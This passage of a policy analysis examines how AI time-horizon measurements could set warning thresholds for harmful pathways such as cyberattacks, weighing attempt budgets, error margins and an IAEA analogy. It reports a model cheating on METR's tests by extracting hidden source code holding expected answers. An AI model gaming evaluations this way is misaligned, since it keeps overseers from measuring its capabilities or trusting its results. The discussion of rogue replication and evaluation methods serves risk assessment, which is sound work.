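Machine ability has been uneven across domains for decades. Computers surpassed the best human players at chess in 1997 but not at Go until 2016, though both are board games that demand long thought. METR cites AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu's remark that chess engines plausibly have a time horizon of years, but a long horizon in chess is not evidence that an engine can write software.

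### Separate horizons and difficulty scales

The most direct solution is to measure a horizon for each domain and compare each step of a pathway with the horizon for its domain, but this is expensive. Liu and colleagues object that METR's approach requires a new human study for every benchmark, and for the most hazardous steps such a study is impossible.

The boundaries between domains are also a matter of judgment. Attacking a website and reverse-engineering a program are both cybersecurity, but they need different skills. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that the new mix of tasks had slightly changed what the horizon measured.

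Tasks could also be ranked by how often AI systems succeed at them, without using hours. BRIDGE builds such a scale before converting it to human time, and the conversion is optional. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each AI system from METR's data and did not convert it to time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizon estimates did. They suggest that METR's method may inadvertently be measuring general ability on its tasks rather than task length.

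An ability score may be the better measure for tracking progress, but it would mean nothing to a legislator, and a step that no system has completed can't be placed on its scale. Using a single score also means assuming that a system that is better at one kind of task is better at the others. A model that improves at programming but not at planning experiments would get a higher score, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that a biological pathway had become easier.

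### Money and the level of expertise

Pricing a task in money can capture some of the training that counting hours misses, because rare skills cost more. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested AI agents on 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Without a hint, the best agent found five of the 40, worth $3,720 in total. These 2025 results are a poor guide to current models, but they show how the measure works. The agent found 12.5% of the flaws but at most 11% of the total reward money, because it missed the flaw with the largest reward.

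However, companies set rewards partly by how much damage a flaw could do and how much they can afford, so a reward doesn't track hours of work as a wage does. At the $100 an hour that METR offered its contractors, the smallest reward would buy six minutes of work and the largest about 305 hours, and the work is unlikely to have differed that much. One flaw in the set let a user delete another customer's project because the software never checked who was making the request. Such a flaw can be serious for the company and still take little skill to exploit. METR's earlier finding that the price of freelance programming jobs didn't predict AI success also suggests that price is a poor measure of the work involved.

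Wages are also an imperfect measure of skill because they depend on where people live and who will employ them. Conti paid an average of $1,800 a month, or about $11 an hour for a 160-hour month. That is a ninth of what METR offered, but Conti's staff were not necessarily nine times less skilled. Wages are more useful for judging whether an attacker could afford to replace people with AI than whether AI could do their work.

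The last alternative is to state who the AI system would replace. "Ten hours for a specialist with a decade of experience" describes a task better than "ten hours", and the Common Criteria already score expertise separately from time. AISI also grades its cyber tasks by the skill they require. But grades are less precise than hours, and they don't transfer well between fields. ABC-Bench's biologists, for example, were specialists in the biology a task required but closer to beginners in the programming.

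The standard the work must meet also matters. For the same tasks and durations, Mertens and colleagues' survey found that 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The right standard varies between the steps of a harmful pathway. A clumsy phishing email may be good enough if the attacker sends thousands, but a nearly correct exploit usually fails.

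### The case for a common unit

AISI keeps using human time because it considers baselines a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives, though it acknowledges that AI systems struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. The argument is still good because two laboratories can time people on the same task and compare results, whereas a label such as "advanced" depends on who assigns it.

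Experts can agree on how long a task takes people. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) uses expert solution time as its only measure of complexity for 753 tasks. Its three annotators agreed closely, with a score of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement doesn't show whether the time predicts an AI system's success. AISI timed only a minority of its tasks, and its claim to objectivity is strongest for those.

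AISI also estimates similar growth in the two domains, with 80% horizons doubling every 4.7 months on its cyber tasks and every 4.2 months on METR's software tasks. The similarity may partly reflect timing, since three months earlier AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber. The two sets of tasks also overlap, because METR's suite includes some cybersecurity.

Even identical growth rates wouldn't show that the hours are equivalent. If every cyber task took people ten times as long as a software task of the same difficulty for AI, cyber horizons would be ten times as long but would double just as fast. In METR's 2025 comparison, for example, computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons but had similar doubling times.

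Doubling times can also mislead about how much a model has improved. In Mertens and colleagues' survey, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than either of AISI's figures. But success in the survey hardly depends on task length, so a small improvement in the success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. Using the slopes given earlier, a year of growth at the survey's rate would raise a 50% chance of success to about 59%, while a year at AISI's slower rate for software would raise it to about 72%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

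If two domains' horizons keep growing at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and an analyst can use it to convert expert-hours in one domain into expert-hours in the other. For example, if one hour of computer use were as hard for today's models as 50 hours of programming, the same would be true for next year's models. The ratio would work at every task length only if success also fell equally steeply in both domains as tasks got longer. Measuring it requires running the same models on timed tasks from each domain. This is feasible for cyber and software, where the results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest a ratio of about four, before any correction for token limits. Hong and colleagues' trial of laboratory bench work can't provide a ratio, because it measured how far people got with an AI system's advice, which gives no horizon for the AI system itself.

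## Setting a horizon threshold against a pathway's duration

Suppose an analyst estimates that a harmful pathway would take an expert 200 hours, measured the same way as a model's horizon. The simplest warning threshold is then a 50% horizon of 200 hours. If the pathway behaves like one long task rather than a chain of steps, a model at that threshold has an even chance of completing it alone in one attempt. Many attackers don't need odds that good, and some can retry or do part of the work themselves, so a warning at 200 hours may come too late.

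### Choosing the warning level

Rearranging the formula for p(t) gives the 50% horizon at which a model has a chance p of completing a pathway of W hours:

h = W × (p / (1 − p))^(1/k)

The table applies this to the 200-hour pathway, with two values of the steepness k.

| What the evaluator wants to rule out | Warning level, k = 1 | Warning level, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of success in one attempt | 800 hours | 1,450 hours |
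| A 50% chance in one attempt | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| A 10% chance in one attempt | 22 hours | 9 hours |
| A 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| A 50% chance when a person checks each of ten 20-hour parts and allows up to three tries at each | 29 hours | 34 hours |

The right success rate depends on how bad the harm is and what happens to the attacker after a failure. For a catastrophe, a 10% chance is too high, which supports using the 22-hour level. An actor whose first failure would bring the police needs much better odds, which is partly why METR thought rogue replication would require success rates far above 50%.

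Anthropic once used a low success rate in its boundary for autonomous replication. Claude 3 would have reached the boundary by passing at least half of a set of tasks, where one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* objected that this boundary is difficult to relate to the risk to society. The boundary is also stricter than it may look, because a model that succeeds at an eight-hour task one time in ten has a 50% horizon of only 53 minutes, assuming a steepness of 1.

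Ten attempts lower the warning level even further, because an attacker then needs only a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt for an even chance of at least one success. The number of attempts depends partly on the attacker's budget. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its 20-hour network attack costs $85, so an attempt at a 200-hour pathway would cost about $850 if cost rises in proportion to length. Zhang sorts threat actors partly by budget, and the two lowest tiers end at $1,000 and $50,000, enough for one attempt and 58 attempts respectively. In a study that Zhang cites, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell within those two tiers.

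The ten-attempt figure is close to a worst case, because it assumes that attempts are independent and that there is no step the model always fails. It also depends on the bottom of the fitted curve, where a small error in the steepness greatly changes the result.

Human help changes the question more than the other choices do. In the last row of the table, a person divides the work, notices failures and orders another try, so the model never has to carry out all 200 hours of work by itself. That person needs enough skill to recognise a failure, which a novice may lack.

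METR (2026) simulated such a partnership in a small game with three players, after two trial runs with one player each. The players worked as if they had AI agents with a horizon of roughly 200 hours, 17 times that of the February 2026 models. They spent all their time understanding results when a task was well within the agents' abilities, and checking the agents' work when it was near the limit. The note's author suggests, with caveats, that such agents might make people three times as productive as the February models did. Productivity would then grow with the horizon to the power 0.39, so a tenfold longer horizon would make people about 2.5 times as productive. On that rough estimate, the help an attacker gets grows gradually with the horizon, without a jump at 200 hours.

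The evaluator also needs a margin for error and time to respond. If the estimate could be too long by a factor e, the response takes L months and horizons double every D months, the warning level becomes

W / (e × 2^(L/D))

If responding takes six months and models' time horizons double every four months, the warning threshold for the 200-hour pathway is 24 hours, allowing for a factor-of-3 error. Allowing for a factor-of-10 error lowers the threshold to 7 hours, which models have already passed.

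Combining every cautious choice makes the threshold too low to be useful. Starting from the ten-attempt level of 14 hours and applying the margin for a factor of 3 and six months gives 1.7 hours. GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025, so the warning would have been in effect since then. An evaluator has to decide which of these choices fit the actor in question and leave out the rest.

### What an error in the estimate costs

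If horizons double every D months, they take D × log₂(W/h) months to grow from h hours to a pathway's duration of W hours. Growing from 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable, to 200 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or about 14.6 months at four months per doubling.

A threefold error in the pathway's length moves the date by about 6 months in either direction, and a tenfold error moves it by about 13 months.

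| True length of the pathway | Reached in, doubling every 4 months | Reached in, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 1.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 67 hours | 8.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 200 hours | 14.6 months | 25.5 months |
| 600 hours | 20.9 months | 36.6 months |
| 2,000 hours | 27.9 months | 48.8 months |

Even a tenfold error in the work estimate shifts the date by little more than a year, which is fairly tolerable for long-range planning. But the consequences depend heavily on the direction of the error. If the pathway really takes 2,000 hours, the evaluator has warned people a year too early. If it takes 20 hours, people who expected more than a year to prepare had about six weeks.

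The calculation assumes a steady trend, which nobody can guarantee. Slowing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the 200-hour date by 11 months. An error in the pathway's length would have to be more than sixfold to shift the date as much. A sudden jump in capability would bring the date forward without warning.

Measured cyber horizons have already exceeded one forecast. Peters wrote that horizon plots are meant for legibility and can't definitively assess risk, but that they let policymakers ask when hour-long or day-long intrusion chains might arrive. His trend put a one-hour horizon in late 2026, but Lyptus Research measured about three hours for models released in February 2026. Even if new tasks and new human times explain much of the gap, a planner who had relied on his trend would have been unprepared.

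The model's horizon can be as uncertain as the pathway's duration. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it discards those attempts, the horizon is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours.

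At four months per doubling, the 200-hour pathway is therefore 17 months away, 6 months away or already within reach. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It is also unclear which treatment suits a harmful pathway. An attacker won't object to a model that breaks rules, but a trick that exploits a flaw in METR's test won't help against a target without that flaw.

The same choice had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes when counting cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when counting it as success.

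Errors in the pathway estimate and the horizon also combine. If each could independently be off by a factor of 3, the typical combined error is a factor of 4.7, or nine months of horizon growth.

No evaluator could confirm a 200-hour horizon with METR's current tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. The suite can't reliably measure even the 24-hour warning level.

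### Time-based thresholds in use

METR judged a 20-hour horizon too short for two threats, rogue replication and AI systems speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The 20-hour figure came from extrapolating a trend, not from a pathway's duration.

For the second threat, METR did reason from the structure of the work. It argued that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would have needed to write it, at least in some areas. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, that review would keep the speed-up below tenfold. A larger gain would require nearly full automation with minimal oversight. This argument supports requiring high reliability, but METR did not convert it into hours, so the conclusion about 20 hours remains a judgement.

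METR also drew on its study of early 2025, which found little or no productivity benefit from AI for experienced open-source developers, although models had hour-long horizons by then. It noted that agents solving difficult coding tasks were making catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

The 20-hour level was above what METR could measure at the time. To find the longest horizon its task suite could measure, METR imagined a composite agent that performed as well on each task as the best real agent had. That composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes once METR removed tasks it suspected were faulty. METR therefore might not have been able to tell that a model had a true horizon of 20 hours.

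By June 2026, METR was basing its conclusion on the long-term trend in capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, instead of a horizon. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out different questions, such as whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm undetected and how much automation is speeding up capability growth inside the company.

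Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, used to include a checkpoint based on task length. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached its threshold for autonomous AI research by showing that the model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks taking 2 to 8 hours. A model that passed the checkpoint was not necessarily dangerous, but Anthropic could no longer rule out the threshold this way.

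Anthropic chose the range by judgement, as a level safely below the threshold, and did not present it as the length of any harmful pathway. Under Anthropic's first policy, models capable of various precursors to autonomous replication triggered its third safety level. The forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* criticised Anthropic for downgrading this trigger to a checkpoint without explaining why.

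The range didn't stay useful for long. In about six months, METR's figures for leading models rose from just above the range's lower end (2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025) to well past its upper end (12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026). In version 3 of the policy, also from February 2026, Anthropic asks instead whether AI could compress two years of progress at the pace of 2018–2024 into one. This threshold is also stated in time, but it measures the speed of a whole field's progress, so it can't be compared with the length of a task. Twice the historical pace is a round number, which suggests that Anthropic chose this threshold by judgement too.

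OpenAI uses named levels. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and says that none reaches "High" in AI self-improvement. An evaluator can use horizons as evidence about such a level, but someone has to decide how many hours correspond to "High".

Zhang notes that governments have mostly enforced openness about these risks without prescribing technical measures, and describes California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act as requiring documentation and transparency. A legislator who wanted to set a limit in expert-hours would have no existing law to copy and no developer's figure calculated by adding up the hours a pathway takes.

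### How long an actor keeps trying

Zhang's taxonomy also includes an attribute called "time horizon", which is easy to confuse with METR's. Zhang's is the length of time over which an actor pursues a harmful goal, including preparation. The five tiers are under 24 hours, one to seven days, up to a month, one to six months, and six months or more.

The tiers measure an actor's persistence in calendar time. Zhang based their boundaries on the terrorism records and Mandiant dwell times discussed earlier, plus some judgement, but not on the length of any pathway. The short tiers are narrow because AI may shorten attacks that used to take longer.

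A tier still gives a limit on labour if we assume a headcount and working hours. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for one to six months, or about 170 to 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week. Another is a criminal group of five people that acts within one to seven days, or 40 to 280 hours in total if each person works eight hours a day. Either actor might have the labour for a 200-hour pathway, but no one in the group could work through a chain of steps longer than 56 hours.

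This suggests a warning level for AI assistance that falls short of full autonomy. Suppose a lone actor can spend 10 hours a week and gives up after a month. That is about 43 hours of labour, too little to complete the 200-hour pathway. An AI system that did just over three quarters of the work would let the actor finish in time, even if the system could never complete the pathway alone. To use the tiers this way, an evaluator has to measure how much labour the system saves, which a horizon doesn't show.

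### Conversion times in nuclear safeguards

For decades, nuclear inspectors have compared the duration of a harmful pathway with a limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Safeguards Glossary defines conversion time as the time required to turn a given material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive device.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
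|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials in chemical compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium with less enrichment, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

The IAEA uses these times to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. Annual inspections would be too infrequent for material that a state could convert in two weeks. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency may accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

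The IAEA deliberately builds a safety margin into its estimates. It assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. It also leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. A real programme starting from nothing would take much longer, so the IAEA errs towards checking too often. An analyst of AI risk could build in a similar margin by assuming that an attacker has finished every step except those where AI might help.

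Conversion times are easier to ground in evidence than expert-hours because the pathway starts from material that inspectors can weigh and ends in a defined physical product. States have carried out this kind of work, and much of the chemistry also has civilian uses, so specialists know roughly how long each stage takes. The IAEA also assumes that the actor is a competent state, so there is no need to estimate whether a novice would ever finish. The widest range in the table spans a factor of 4, whereas the plausible totals for the SolarWinds attack spanned a factor of almost 400.

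Inspectors also have a simpler comparison to make than AI evaluators. They compare two calendar intervals, and they control how often they visit. Conversion times change slowly enough for the agency to use the same table for years. An AI evaluator compares hours of labour with a success curve, and the horizon on that curve may double before the next assessment.

Even so, the IAEA calls its figures estimates and states in its glossary that no single factor determines the range of one to three weeks. The figures are usable partly because their assumptions and exclusions appear next to them. A figure in expert-hours, such as AISI's 20 hours for its simulated network attack, also needs its assumptions and exclusions stated beside it.
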